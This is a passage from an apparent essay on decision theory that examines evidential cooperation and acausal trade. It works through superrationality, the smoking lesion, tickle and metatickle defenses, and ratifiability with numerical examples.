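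Common rationality guarantees agreement only if exactly one answer is rational. Even then, it does not guarantee cooperation. A defender of CDT can accept that perfectly rational players all choose alike and still hold that they all defect. The argument has force for someone who does not yet know which answer is rational and treats her own conclusion as evidence about it. It also requires the other players to be good at finding that answer. Specialists disagree about Newcomb's problem, which suggests that intelligence and training are not enough to find it.

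Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends and colleagues in 1983, with more complicated payoffs than in Oesterheld's version. Each person chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their games with all nineteen others. A game paid each player $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each person would have earned $57 in total if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

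With these payoffs, a player should cooperate on evidential grounds if 3p₁ is greater than 1 + 4p₀. If she thinks each of the others will match her with the same probability whichever answer she gives, that probability has to exceed 5/7, or about 71 percent. The players split fourteen to six, so anyone in the group who was certain that all twenty would answer alike was wrong. But the players may still have been right to see some correlation, because d measures how a player's expectations ought to shift with her own choice, and a single split is compatible with many values of d. A player who had no idea beforehand whether most people would cooperate could reasonably have taken her own answer as a clue.

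### What the agent already knows about the others

An agent's own choice is weaker evidence about the others' choices the more the agent already knows about them. In Oesterheld's *Devious postal worker*, a player in the $2-and-$5 donation game takes a postcard marked C to the post office. The clerk, who predicts the players' answers almost perfectly, tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect and lets her change her answer. She now expects about one of the others to cooperate whether she sends C or D, so d is close to zero and she should switch to D under EDT. EDT would also favor switching if the clerk had said that all the others were cooperating.

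The other players hear similar predictions from the clerk, and each of them defects for the same reason. Each now gets only about $5, instead of the $38 each would have received if all had cooperated without hearing a prediction. The information is useful to each player individually but harmful when everyone has it. Oesterheld, adapting a remark by Paul Almond, concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", and recommends committing, before the clerk speaks, to cooperate whatever he says. An EDT agent who has made no such commitment has no reason to cooperate once she has heard the prediction.

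Partial information has the same effect in a milder form. Suppose a player thinks that any share of cooperators in the population, from none to all, is equally likely, and regards herself as a typical member of it. Her own choice is then one observation from that population, and the standard rule for updating such an estimate gives d = 1/3. If she has already seen the answers of n people in earlier games, the rule gives

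d = 1/(n + 3)

In the donation game, she should cooperate only if d exceeds 5/38, so she should cooperate after seeing four earlier answers and defect after seeing five, whatever those answers were. Twenty answers, as many as Hofstadter collected, would reduce d to about 0.04. It would fall less if she had a particular reason to think she resembled her present partners more than the earlier players. The example helps explain why Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little on Earth.

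Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people were more willing to cooperate when they did not know the other player's move. Students played prisoner's dilemmas on computers against a series of opponents, and in some rounds learned the opponent's move before making their own. When they knew that the opponent had defected, 3 percent cooperated, and when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, 16 percent did. When they did not know, 37 percent cooperated. Some of them must therefore have been disposed to cooperate when they did not know the opponent's move, even though they would have defected on learning it, whichever move it was.

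EDT can account for this pattern, since d is zero once the opponent's move is known and may be positive before that. Shafir and Tversky described it as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without believing that they can. Players who do not know the other's move may also pay more attention to what would be best for both. The experiment recorded how people chose, but not whether cooperators were more likely to have cooperative opponents, so it gives no estimate of d.

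### Probabilities that no observation can correct

Measuring d directly would be difficult even with much better experiments, because d is the difference between two conditional probabilities and the agent makes only one of the two conditions true. If she refuses, nothing that happens afterwards is direct evidence of how likely her partner was to comply conditional on her complying.

Suppose two people must decide together whether to pay in the 1-for-3 deal. Both think the partner is 30 percent likely to pay if they refuse. One thinks the partner is 90 percent likely to pay if they pay, which makes d 0.6 and paying worthwhile. The other thinks the partner is only 50 percent likely to pay in that case, which makes d 0.2 and refusing better. If they refuse, finding out what the partner did would test only the 30 percent estimate, on which they already agree. In an acausal deal, they wouldn't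 find out what the partner did anyway.

The problem is worse for deterministic agents. An agent's program outputs either "comply" or "refuse", so one of the two conditions is mathematically impossible, although she can't yet tell which. There may be no fact about what her partner's program would have done if hers had produced the other output. Two very capable agents could then agree on every mathematical and empirical question that has an answer and still estimate d differently, because they learned to reason by different rules of thumb.

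Such a disagreement can block a deal indefinitely. Alice considers making a cooperative commitment but doesn't, because she expects, based on her rules of thumb, that Bob would respond badly. Bob would in fact have reciprocated, and is surprised that she holds back. Since she never makes the commitment, neither finds out whether they were wrong about what would follow from it. Talking may not help. If Alice announces that she will cooperate provided Bob says a certain word, he still has to use his own rules of thumb to estimate how she would behave if he said it.

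Alice could occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens, but this requires a sacrifice, may upset an arrangement that was already working, and teaches her nothing if she never observes Bob's response. A more promising proposal is to compare the methods behind the two estimates. An agent uses the same general methods to think about both of her options, and can test them on many other questions whose answers she does learn. People who disagree about d could therefore track how well their methods predict, and rely more on those with the better record. Better still, they could pool all their methods and observations from the start instead of averaging their final numbers. One model for this proposal is logical induction, a formal theory in which rules for predicting mathematical facts bet against one another and the successful ones gain influence.

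This assumes that a method that does well on checkable questions also does well on uncheckable ones. The agents also risk learning too much, because the study that improves their estimates might reveal what the partner actually does. They would then be in the same position as the player at the post office.

Another reply is that agents can create a correlation instead of discovering one. Both could base their actions on the result of a third computation, such as a simple rule for dividing gains, which each could understand without understanding the other agent. But each must still judge how likely the other is to adopt the rule if she adopts it herself, and this is the same kind of conditional probability that is in dispute.

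The difficulty also arises outside acausal trade. A doctor who treats a patient never sees how that patient would have fared untreated, but she can still make a good estimate from similar untreated patients. Comparable evidence exists for near copies, since anyone can run similar programs on similar inputs and see how often they agree. Nobody has a comparable sample of deals between unrelated civilisations, so estimates of d for those deals rest almost entirely on generalisation, and this is where rules of thumb are most likely to diverge.

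### Partners who tend to do the opposite

It seems strange to treat an agent's choice as evidence that others do the opposite, unless we have some special information about her. Oesterheld considers someone who thinks that about 0.1 percent of the agents who consider ECL decide to cooperate, and who then learns that one agent, picked at random, cooperates. The natural response is to raise the estimate slightly. If that agent were negatively correlated with the rest, the right response would be to lower it. A few eccentric agents may reason as others do and then invert the conclusion, but evolution is unlikely to have produced many of them.

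Large groups also leave little room for negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Oesterheld turns this into a bound on covariances, which has a simple form when all n agents are equally likely to cooperate. The variance of the total number of cooperators cannot be negative, and it follows that

average over i of Σⱼ dᵢⱼ ≥ −1

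where dᵢⱼ is how much more likely agent j is to cooperate if agent i does. An average agent's cooperation can therefore be evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among all the others. In the other direction, it can be evidence of up to n − 1 more. Oesterheld takes this asymmetry as a tentative reason to act as if positive correlations predominate. The bound applies only to the average, however, and a particular agent could be an exception.

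The bound does not limit the number of agents who choose as she does but want the opposite of what she wants. These agents matter for the argument in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, that an altruist who is unsure between EDT and CDT should usually follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. In the paper's main example, the transparent box in Newcomb's problem holds one dose of a life-saving cure, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. If the predictor is 99 percent reliable, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives in expectation according to EDT, while two-boxing saves one more life according to CDT.

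An agent with only 1 percent confidence in EDT would need the stakes under EDT to be 11.25 times as large for one-boxing to be the better choice. Suppose other agents face the same problem, and her one-boxing makes each of them 1 percent more likely to one-box. Each of them then adds a hundredth of her own stake to the stakes under EDT, so 1,025 of them are enough. The stakes under CDT stay the same because she has no influence on what the others do.

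The calculation requires the others' successes to be good by her own values. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent whose "evil twin" decides exactly as she does but gives his winnings, half the size of hers, to an organisation that undoes her charity's work. This halves the stakes under EDT. With enough such twins, one-boxing would be bad news on balance. MacAskill and colleagues consider these cases rare. They also discuss agents who tend to two-box when she one-boxes, and argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these agents exactly cancelled out the positively correlated ones. If they outweighed the positively correlated ones, the stakes under EDT would still be high, but EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

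That reply doesn't help an agent who cannot tell whether helpful or harmful correlations predominate. If she thinks the two are equally likely to predominate, and by similar amounts, their contributions to her expected utility cancel, even if the actual numbers are very unequal. Critics of the wager have argued that we may be in this position with regard to evil twins. Selection favours effective ways of making decisions, but the same ways can serve opposite goals. She also can't simply investigate and then act on the answer. If her twins on both sides did the same, the majority and the minority would reach opposite conclusions about which side they were on. They would then be deciding on different evidence, which would weaken the correlation between the two sides.

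Agents whose decisions are correlated probably do have similar values more often than opposed ones. An agent knows of at least one case, her own, in which her way of deciding occurs together with her values. Evolution may also produce some aims, such as avoiding suffering, much more often than their opposites, and the same background may shape both how agents decide and what they want. It is therefore reasonable to expect more friendly twins than evil ones, which supports the wager. But Buhler and DiGiovanni also cite the tendency for correlated agents to share values as an argument against ECL.

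## Screening off and the tickle defense

A player who learns what the others will do gets no further evidence about them from her own choice. Self-knowledge can have the same effect. If she discovers what inclines her to cooperate, and knows that the same cause influences the others, she may learn nothing more about what they will do by cooperating.

Philosophers describe this loss with a term from Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. A fact T *screens off* an act A from a state S when

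P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

Someone who knows T then gives S the same probability whether or not she also learns that A has occurred.

Reichenbach had events of all kinds in mind, not only acts. One of his examples is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat together and sometimes share bad food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets the chance of bad food at one night in ten, and each actor's chance of falling ill at 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. The probability that the leading lady is ill is then 0.17, rising to 0.43 given that the leading man is ill. But given that the food was bad, it is 0.8 whether he is ill or not, and given that the food was fine, it is 0.1 either way. Reichenbach held that whenever two events are positively correlated and neither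 causes the other, they have a common cause that screens them off from each other in this way.

### The smoking lesion

In the standard example in decision theory, smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose half the population has the lesion. People with it get cancer with probability 0.8, and people without it with probability 0.1. Everyone with the lesion feels an urge to smoke and nobody else does. Nine in ten people with the urge smoke, and so does one in ten of the rest.

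Ninety percent of smokers have the lesion, so the probability of cancer is 0.73 given smoking and 0.17 given abstaining. If the pleasure of smoking has a value of 1 and cancer has a value of −100, the expected value is −72 for smoking and −17 for abstaining. EDT therefore seems to recommend abstaining, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer.

Now suppose the agent notices that she has the urge. Her probability of cancer is then 0.8 whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth −79 and abstaining −80, so EDT recommends smoking. If she notices that she has no urge but would still enjoy a cigarette, the figures are −9 and −10, and EDT again recommends smoking. The urge is a *tickle*, an introspectible sign of the common cause. According to the tickle defense, EDT gives the right advice in such cases because a reasonable agent takes her tickles into account.

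The urge doesn't have to be a reliable sign of the lesion. Suppose many healthy people feel it too, so that only 60 percent of people with the urge have the lesion. As long as the lesion affects smoking only through the urge, smokers and abstainers who feel the urge have the lesion equally often, and the agent's probability of cancer is 0.52 whether or not she smokes. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, makes the point with a causal diagram in which a gene replaces the lesion. The tickle lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so taking the tickle into account has the same effect as taking the gene into account.

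Evidentialists wanted this result because medical cases are a more serious objection to their view than Newcomb's problem is. People disagree about how many boxes to take, so an evidentialist can simply take one, but giving up a harmless pleasure is much harder to defend. *Egan and Agents*, a paper on rival counterexamples to EDT and CDT, discusses Huw Price's example of Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors discover that a pre-migrainous state causes both the migraines and the craving for chocolate. An intelligent person with no training in decision theory would tell Coco to keep eating chocolate.

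The tickle defense also had a more theoretical motive. Ellery Eells, who developed it in the early 1980s, argued that EDT could reach CDT's recommendations, including two-boxing, without using any notion of causation. Huttegger illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

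### A shared disposition in the 1-for-3 deal

The 1-for-3 deal can have the same structure as the smoking lesion. Suppose the agent and her partner share a disposition that is either cooperative or uncooperative, and she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Each complies with probability 0.9 if the disposition is cooperative and 0.1 if it is uncooperative. Given the disposition, their choices are independent.

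If she complied, her probability that the disposition is cooperative would rise to 0.9, and if she refused, it would fall to 0.1. Then p₁ is 0.82, p₀ is 0.18 and d is 0.64, the same as for near copies who slip one time in ten, so EDT recommends complying.

If she learns that the disposition is cooperative, she expects her partner to comply with probability 0.9 whatever she does. Then d is zero, and refusing gives her 2.7 while complying gives her 1.7. If she learns that it is uncooperative, refusing gives her 0.3 and complying gives her −0.7. She should therefore refuse whichever she learns, although she should have complied before learning it. If her partner learns it too, he also refuses, and both end with nothing.

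Partial self-knowledge has a weaker effect. If r is her probability that the disposition is cooperative, then

d = 0.64r(1 − r) / (0.09 + 0.64r(1 − r))

| Probability that the disposition is cooperative | p₁ | p₀ | d | Value of complying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
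| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.70 | 2.70 |

EDT switches from recommending compliance to recommending refusal when r reaches about 0.92. At 0.9, complying would hardly change her opinion of her partner, since she already expects both of them to be cooperative. Refusing would surprise her and cut her confidence in the disposition to 0.5, so nearly all the remaining evidence comes from what she would learn by refusing. The switching point rises with the benefit, to about 0.999 if each party could give the other 100 units instead of 3.

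A little self-knowledge may be enough to pass the switching point in the 1-for-3 deal. Suppose she remembers facing a similar choice once, with the same disposition, and complying. That memory raises r from 0.5 to 0.9, and she should comply again. If she remembers complying twice, r is about 0.99 and she should refuse.

A felt inclination can remove the evidence more quickly than memories can. If her disposition influences her only through a felt pull toward paying her unit or keeping it, then d is zero as soon as she notices which way she is pulled. She can still be quite unsure what her underlying disposition is, as with the unreliable urge to smoke.

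### A dilemma for acausal trade

An evidentialist who uses the tickle defense to justify smoking therefore seems to lose the argument for complying. If agents usually know enough about their motives that smoking gives them no further evidence about whether they have the lesion, they should usually know enough that complying gives them no further evidence about whether their partners comply. If they usually know less than that, EDT can recommend complying, but it will also recommend that some people give up smoking even though it wouldn't harm them.

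This is a problem for anyone who wants EDT to recommend both smoking and cooperating with distant strangers, though it need not be one for Eells, who wanted EDT to agree with CDT.

Another repair to EDT may not help. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test that doesn't require the agent to feel anything. The agent takes a feature of the world that matters to her and is correlated with her options but not caused by them, and supposes first that it is present and then that it is absent. If Coco is not in the pre-migrainous state, imagining himself eating chocolate will wrongly suggest that he is, and if he is in that state, imagining himself abstaining will wrongly suggest that he is not. Since one side of his comparison must mislead him, the paper recommends that he give the state the same probability under both options, and he then eats the chocolate. But a partner's compliance is also a feature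 of this kind, and giving it the same probability under both options sets d to zero, so the agent refuses.

### Whether trade differs from the medical cases

Oesterheld considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the dilemma, in which chewing gum protects against fatal throat abscesses. A gene makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Among carriers, abscesses kill 89 percent of those who chew gum and 99 percent of those who do not. Among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing helps both groups, but gum-chewers die far more often overall because most of them carry the gene. A critic can say that anyone who cooperates because of a correlation should avoid gum for the same reason.

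Oesterheld answers that the two correlations have different sources. The gene is correlated with chewing because it causally influences people's decisions. The correlation between similar reasoners is more like a logical one, since if one implementation of a decision algorithm cooperates, every other implementation cooperates too. One can therefore consistently ignore the correlation with the gene and act on the correlation with other reasoners. Oesterheld mentions two theories that do so, Wolfgang Spohn's variant of CDT and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

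This shows that a theory can recommend both chewing and cooperating, but it helps EDT less. EDT uses only conditional probabilities, so equally strong correlations count equally whatever produces them. The contrast is also less sharp for people than for copies of a program. If two people reason alike, something made them alike, such as their genes, their teachers or similar evolutionary pressures. In the shared-disposition example, the disposition is a common cause just as the gene is, and learning about it has the same effect. EDT can treat the cases differently only if they differ in what the agent can know before she acts.

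Another of Oesterheld's arguments comes closer to providing one. The people in the study presumably did not know that gum would protect them, so the gene probably worked by making them want gum. Someone who has read the study and chews because she has calculated that chewing is best has a different reason. If a sprinkler has watered the lawn, wet grass is no evidence of rain, because the sprinkler already explains it. In the same way, her calculation explains her chewing, so her chewing is no evidence that she carries the gene.

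If an agent complies with a deal because she has worked out that she should, her compliance is poor evidence that she has a generous temperament, but good evidence that a partner reasoning about the same problem in the same way will comply too. She can feel her temperament in advance, but she does not know what she will conclude until she has finished reasoning.

Arif Ahmed made a similar distinction in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length defense of EDT. Ahmed's version of the tickle defense has two premises: the undesirable condition affects the agent's choice only through her present beliefs and desires, and she knows those well enough that her choice gives her no further evidence about the condition. Ahmed considers both plausible in a realistic smoking lesion case. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the players may also resemble each other in how they get from their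 beliefs and desires to a decision, or in how they carry it out. A player's knowledge of her own motives would not remove that part of the correlation.

The remainder must be large enough to justify the trade. Suppose the agent knows her temperament perfectly. She assigns probability m to the possibility that she and her partner will settle the question by the same train of thought, whose conclusion she cannot yet predict. Otherwise, they will choose independently, with the same overall chance of complying. In this model d equals m, so she should keep the 1-for-3 deal only if m is above 1/3. That is plausible for two people with the same training, but it is a lot to assume about a stranger from another civilisation.

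A medical condition can also influence choices through reasoning rather than desire. Suppose the lesion has no effect on cravings but makes people easily persuaded by arguments for indulging themselves. A woman who has no urge to smoke but argues herself into it then has reason to suspect that she has the lesion, which she could not have detected by introspection beforehand. EDT recommends that she abstain, and an evidentialist who treats correlated reasoning as evidence in acausal trade has to do the same here. Such a lesion is much stranger than one that causes cravings, and the evidentialist may reasonably doubt that intuitions about it are worth much, but she can no longer say that EDT never recommends abstaining when it is pointless.

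### Where tickles fail

Critics soon found other gaps in the defense, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published *Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong* in 1983. These gaps make it harder for an evidentialist to justify smoking, but some of them help the case for acausal trade. If an agent's self-knowledge doesn't screen off the correlation between her choice and the lesion, it may also fail to screen off the correlation between her choice and her partner's.

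The common cause may be something the agent cannot detect by introspection. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, imagines a man in a cinema who would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, and who has decided to stay in his seat. He believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too quickly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn for sale. He also thinks he is very suggestible and would change his mind only under the influence of this signal. His going to the lobby would therefore be an almost certain sign of popcorn, so according to EDT he should go, although he is nearly sure that there is none.

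Sobel adds that screening off would not be enough to save EDT here. If the man became convinced that he was going to the lobby, he would also become convinced that there was popcorn. Actually going would then give him no further evidence, yet EDT would still recommend it. Screening off leads to CDT's answer in the smoking lesion and the 1-for-3 deal because one option is better in every state, whereas going for popcorn is better only if there is some.

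Some agents fail to notice motives that they could notice, or don't act on their motives in any orderly way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis in 1981 and John Pollock in 2010 objected that a decision theory should advise such agents correctly too. Eells also thought it desirable for a theory to apply to less sophisticated agents. But his extension of the defense, in which the agent's beliefs and desires serve as the tickle, requires more self-knowledge than noticing an urge does.

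A tickle may also reveal only part of what connects the act with the state. If two conditions each cause both smoking and cancer, noticing the urge from one still leaves a correlation due to the other. A correlation can also remain when a single cause comes in degrees. A woman who knows only that she has some urge to smoke may learn from giving in to it that the urge was strong.

Nancy Cartwright has argued that two effects can remain correlated even given complete knowledge of their common cause. She imagines a factory process that produces a chemical with probability 0.8 and produces a pollutant whenever it produces the chemical. Once the process has started, the probability of getting both is 0.8, although it would be 0.64 if they were independent. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists. The chemical and the pollutant also come from one process in one place, and it is hard to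 see what comparable process could link two agents who are out of contact.

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, relies on a case by Bas van Fraassen in which the leftover correlation arises after the decision. Each player in a twin prisoner's dilemma may decide on one act and accidentally perform the other, and the two players tend to slip on the same occasions. The slips do not come from their beliefs or desires, so knowing those would not screen off one player's act from the other's. EDT would then recommend cooperating even to a player who knew her own motives perfectly.

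This is less useful for trade than it looks. Suppose both parties to the 1-for-3 deal have decided to refuse, and one time in ten both pay by accident. The agent's paying is then conclusive evidence that her partner pays, and d is 1. But deciding to pay is worth −0.6 to her, while deciding to refuse is worth 0.2. If she decided to pay, her partner would still pay only one time in ten, and on those same occasions she would accidentally keep her unit. An evidentialist can avoid this problem by comparing decisions instead of the acts that follow them.

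In reply to van Fraassen's case, Eells and Elliott Sober argued that decision theory is inappropriate to the extent that an agent expects her slips to fit the correlation, because her deliberation then makes less difference to what she does. Armendt answered that slips can be correlated without making any act inevitable, so choosing well still matters and EDT still gives bad advice. Sobel accepts that the case is possible but finds it implausible. A stroke might keep a prisoner from carrying out his decision, but he has no reason to think that the other prisoner would have one at the same moment.

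### When it is best to do nothing

Vassend grants that the tickle defense works for the smoking gene but questions whether the method behind it works everywhere. The gene is a *confounder*, a variable that produces a correlation between an act and a state the act doesn't cause. Sophisticated evidentialists in effect hold the relevant confounders fixed. Vassend argues that even this version of EDT cannot reproduce some ordinary causal reasoning.

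In one example, a computer works well but occasionally freezes. Its owner knows nothing about computers and has no repair shop nearby. She reasons that leaving it alone will not change how likely it is to work and that tampering with it will make it less likely to work, so she should leave it alone. Vassend argues that EDT cannot accept both premises.

A simple example shows why. A machine works only when its visible part matches its hidden part. The hidden part is equally likely to be in either of two positions, and the visible part matches it, say, nine times in ten, so the machine works with probability 0.9 if its owner leaves it alone. If she forces the visible part into either position, it no longer follows the hidden part, and the probability falls to 0.5.

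The conflict is easiest to see if the owner assigns probabilities to her own acts, although Vassend does not assume that she does. If she is 80 percent likely to leave the machine alone, her overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Given that she leaves it alone, the probability is 0.9, so by the evidential measure doing nothing improves the machine's prospects. This follows whenever she has some chance of tampering, because the overall probability is then an average of 0.9 and a lower figure. CDT compares each intervention with the undisturbed machine, so it is consistent with the view that doing nothing makes no difference and tampering does harm.

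With these figures, EDT still recommends leaving the machine alone, and an evidentialist may say that a decision theory need do no more. Vassend replies that people in such situations often have no exact probabilities and can reach the right answer only by reasoning from the two premises. Vassend also thinks a complete theory should explain why the better act is better. This objection is serious for Eells's attempt to get causal advice without causal notions. It is less serious for the case for acausal trade, which depends on EDT departing from causal advice when a partner's choice is correlated with the agent's own.

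## The metatickle defense and ratifiable choices

The tickle defense applies only to agents who feel a tickle. Eells wanted a defense of EDT that any rational agent could use, so he replaced the felt urge with a *metatickle*, a proposition describing the agent's beliefs and desires. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he claims that EDT then prescribes the same choices as CDT and the principle of dominance, both in the alleged counterexamples and in general. If he is right, an evidentialist who knows her own beliefs and desires will not keep an acausal deal.

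### Eells's argument

The argument concerns acts that are signs of a state but do not cause it. It has four premises:

1. The act and the state have a common cause.
2. The common cause can lead a rational agent to perform the act only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which the act is the best one available.
3. The agent believes that the common cause works in this way.
4. The agent knows what her beliefs and desires are.

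If the premises hold, the metatickle T screens off the act from the state S, just as a felt urge does in the smoking lesion problem.

In the 1-for-3 deal, S is the partner's compliance. Once the agent has taken T into account, she thinks her partner is equally likely to comply whatever she does, so she refuses, as CDT recommends. A partner who knows himself equally well also refuses, so both get nothing.

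This result has a technical problem if T completely settles what a rational agent does. The other act then has probability zero given T, so the probability of S given T and that act is undefined. The comparison makes sense only if the agent has some small chance of doing what she did not choose. Armendt includes such slips in a summary of the defense, provided their direction follows no pattern that would restore the correlation.

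### The premises applied to a deal

Two agents trained in the same tradition have an obvious common cause, but agents of unrelated origin that compute the same thing may not have one. They may agree only because the problem has one correct answer, as two people do when they work out the same sum.

Huttegger thinks the argument does not require a common cause, and Eells himself later dropped that assumption. The argument requires only that the agent's beliefs and desires already contain all the information her act could give her about the state. But someone halfway through a sum may know exactly what she believes and wants without knowing the answer, and when she works it out she will also learn what others doing the sum correctly get.

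Ahmed's point about shared ways of reaching a decision suggests that an agent's beliefs and desires may also fail to settle her choice. Suppose she knows all her beliefs and desires but is equally likely to end up following EDT or CDT. If her partner is 90 percent likely to end up following the same theory as she does, d is 0.8, and her self-knowledge does not prevent the deal.

Eells excludes this possibility by assuming that a *rational evaluation* leads from the agent's beliefs and desires to her choice. The assumption is harmless for a smoker who will choose by her cravings and isn't wondering which decision theory is true, but much less so in acausal trade, where the parties may be uncertain which theory is true.

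The defense can work even if the partner does not share the agent's beliefs and desires. If her act is connected with his only through her own beliefs and desires, knowing them is enough to screen off his act from hers, whatever his motives are and however poorly he understands them. Eells's argument can therefore apply even when the two have the different values that make trade worthwhile.

Self-knowledge on one side can end a deal. Suppose the agent knows her own mind but her partner does not know his. She refuses. If he complies because he takes his choice to be evidence about hers, she gets 3 and he loses 1. But if he knows that she reasons as Eells recommends, he expects her to refuse whatever he does. His d is then zero too, and he refuses although he has learned nothing about himself.

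### Agents without full self-knowledge

Lewis accepted in 1981 that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents. Something besides such an agent's beliefs and desires may influence her choices, or she may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until she acts. EDT can still imply that she should one-box, which Lewis considered a mistake.

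Lewis's partly rational agent helps defenders of acausal trade, because EDT can still recommend that she comply. But her reason for complying depends on a deficiency in self-knowledge, so she would lose that reason if she came to know herself better.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT is demanding too. It requires an agent to identify and weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, which may also be beyond a partly rational person. Huttegger thinks we should compare the best version of each theory and ask separately who can use them. An agent also can't be guided by a theory unless she can supply the probabilities and utilities it uses. This takes less conscious insight than it may seem to. Huttegger cites Robert Stalnaker's remark that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can also have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs.

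I do not need perfect introspection to compare two expected utilities, however, and neither does Lewis's agent.

She may know her probabilities to within a few points, which is enough to see that complying scores higher, and still be unsure enough of her motives that d stays above 1/3. Huttegger's reply shows that EDT and CDT can agree for ideal agents, but Lewis was asking about agents like her.

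Huttegger concedes that even an agent with full access to her beliefs and desires may find that they do not screen off the state from her choice, for example because she thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Huttegger sees nothing obviously irrational in this, but says that such an agent does not regard herself as acting with *integrity*, which means choosing purely on the basis of her credences, utilities and a decision rule she endorses. She is partly an observer of her own behaviour, waiting to see what hidden factors will make her do. A CDT agent can be in the same position if she makes the choice CDT recommends without believing that her reasons alone determine it.

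This is a fair description of someone who expects a hidden temperament to decide for her. It fits less well when two people's choices are correlated because they apply the same rule to the same problem, since each may endorse the rule and act on it alone. Huttegger could answer that such people have not finished deliberating, and will know what the rule recommends once they finish.

### Jeffrey's final credences and ratifiable choices

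Jeffrey's 1981 version of the defense relies on what the agent knows at the end of deliberation. He held that people act on the credences and desires they have then, not on those they started with. A prisoner who has made up his mind already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice, Jeffrey wrote, "as I will know when I have acted".

Suppose an agent in the 1-for-3 deal decides to pay, and her decision is evidence that raises her probability that her partner will pay to 0.82. If carrying out the decision gives her no further evidence, that probability stays at 0.82 whether or not she hands over the unit. Keeping the unit then has an expected value of 2.46, and paying has an expected value of 1.46, so by her own estimate she would do better not to carry out her decision.

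Jeffrey turned this thought into a requirement, that a choice should be *ratifiable*. Sobel states it precisely. Let a* be the decision to do a, and let V(b | a*) be the conditional expected utility of performing b, given that one has finally decided on a. Then a is ratifiable if and only if

V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*) for every alternative b

In Jeffrey's words, one should choose "for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". In the 1-for-3 deal, with d at 0.64, only refusing passes the test:

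| Final decision | Probability that the partner pays | Value of then paying | Value of then not paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay | 0.82 | 1.46 | 2.46 |
| Not to pay | 0.18 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

Ordinary EDT recommends paying because carrying out a decision to pay has a value of 1.46, while carrying out a decision not to pay has a value of 0.54. The ratifiability test instead compares the two values within each row, where not paying is always better by 1, the cost of paying.

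Jeffrey's own example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner serves four years if both confess and one year if neither does. A lone confessor goes free while the other prisoner serves ten years. If the prisoners are almost certain to choose alike, EDT recommends silence, with an expected sentence of about one year instead of four. But a prisoner who had decided on silence would do better to confess and go free. One who had decided to confess would do worse by staying silent, so confessing is the only ratifiable choice.

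The test requires a gap between deciding and performing, and it is unclear why that gap should matter to someone considering a deal. Jeffrey does not count a change of mind as a failure to carry out a decision. The 2.46 in the table therefore applies to an agent who finally decides to pay and is then prevented, perhaps by a stroke. She cannot get it by deciding differently, because deciding not to pay would put her in the second row. A defender of trade can reasonably say that she is choosing between decisions, and that the decision to pay is the better one to have made.

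Some defenders of CDT also deny that a rational choice has to be ratifiable. Armendt discusses a problem by Eells and William Harper in which an accurate predictor has forecast whether the agent will take option C:

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor did not forecast C |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 5 | 1 |
| **Option B** | 2 | 3 |
| **Option C** | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. An agent who had settled on A would wish she had taken B, and one who had settled on C would wish she had taken A. CDT recommends B if her initial probability that the predictor forecast C is below 1/3, C if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if it is above 1/2. Eells and Harper thought this showed that CDT needed supplementing. Armendt thinks the agent should do as CDT recommends, and that ratifiability is a pleasant feature of most good choices rather than a condition on them. EDT recommends C, which is worth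 about 4 against 3 for B, so an evidentialist who insisted on ratifiability would again choose an option with lower expected value.

### How much self-knowledge ratifiability assumes

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability differently. The agent supposes that she performs an act, rather than merely decides on it, and updates her probabilities for the states accordingly. She then uses those probabilities to compare all her options by CDT's formula. The act is ratifiable if it does at least as well as every alternative. Refusing is again the only ratifiable option in the 1-for-3 deal.

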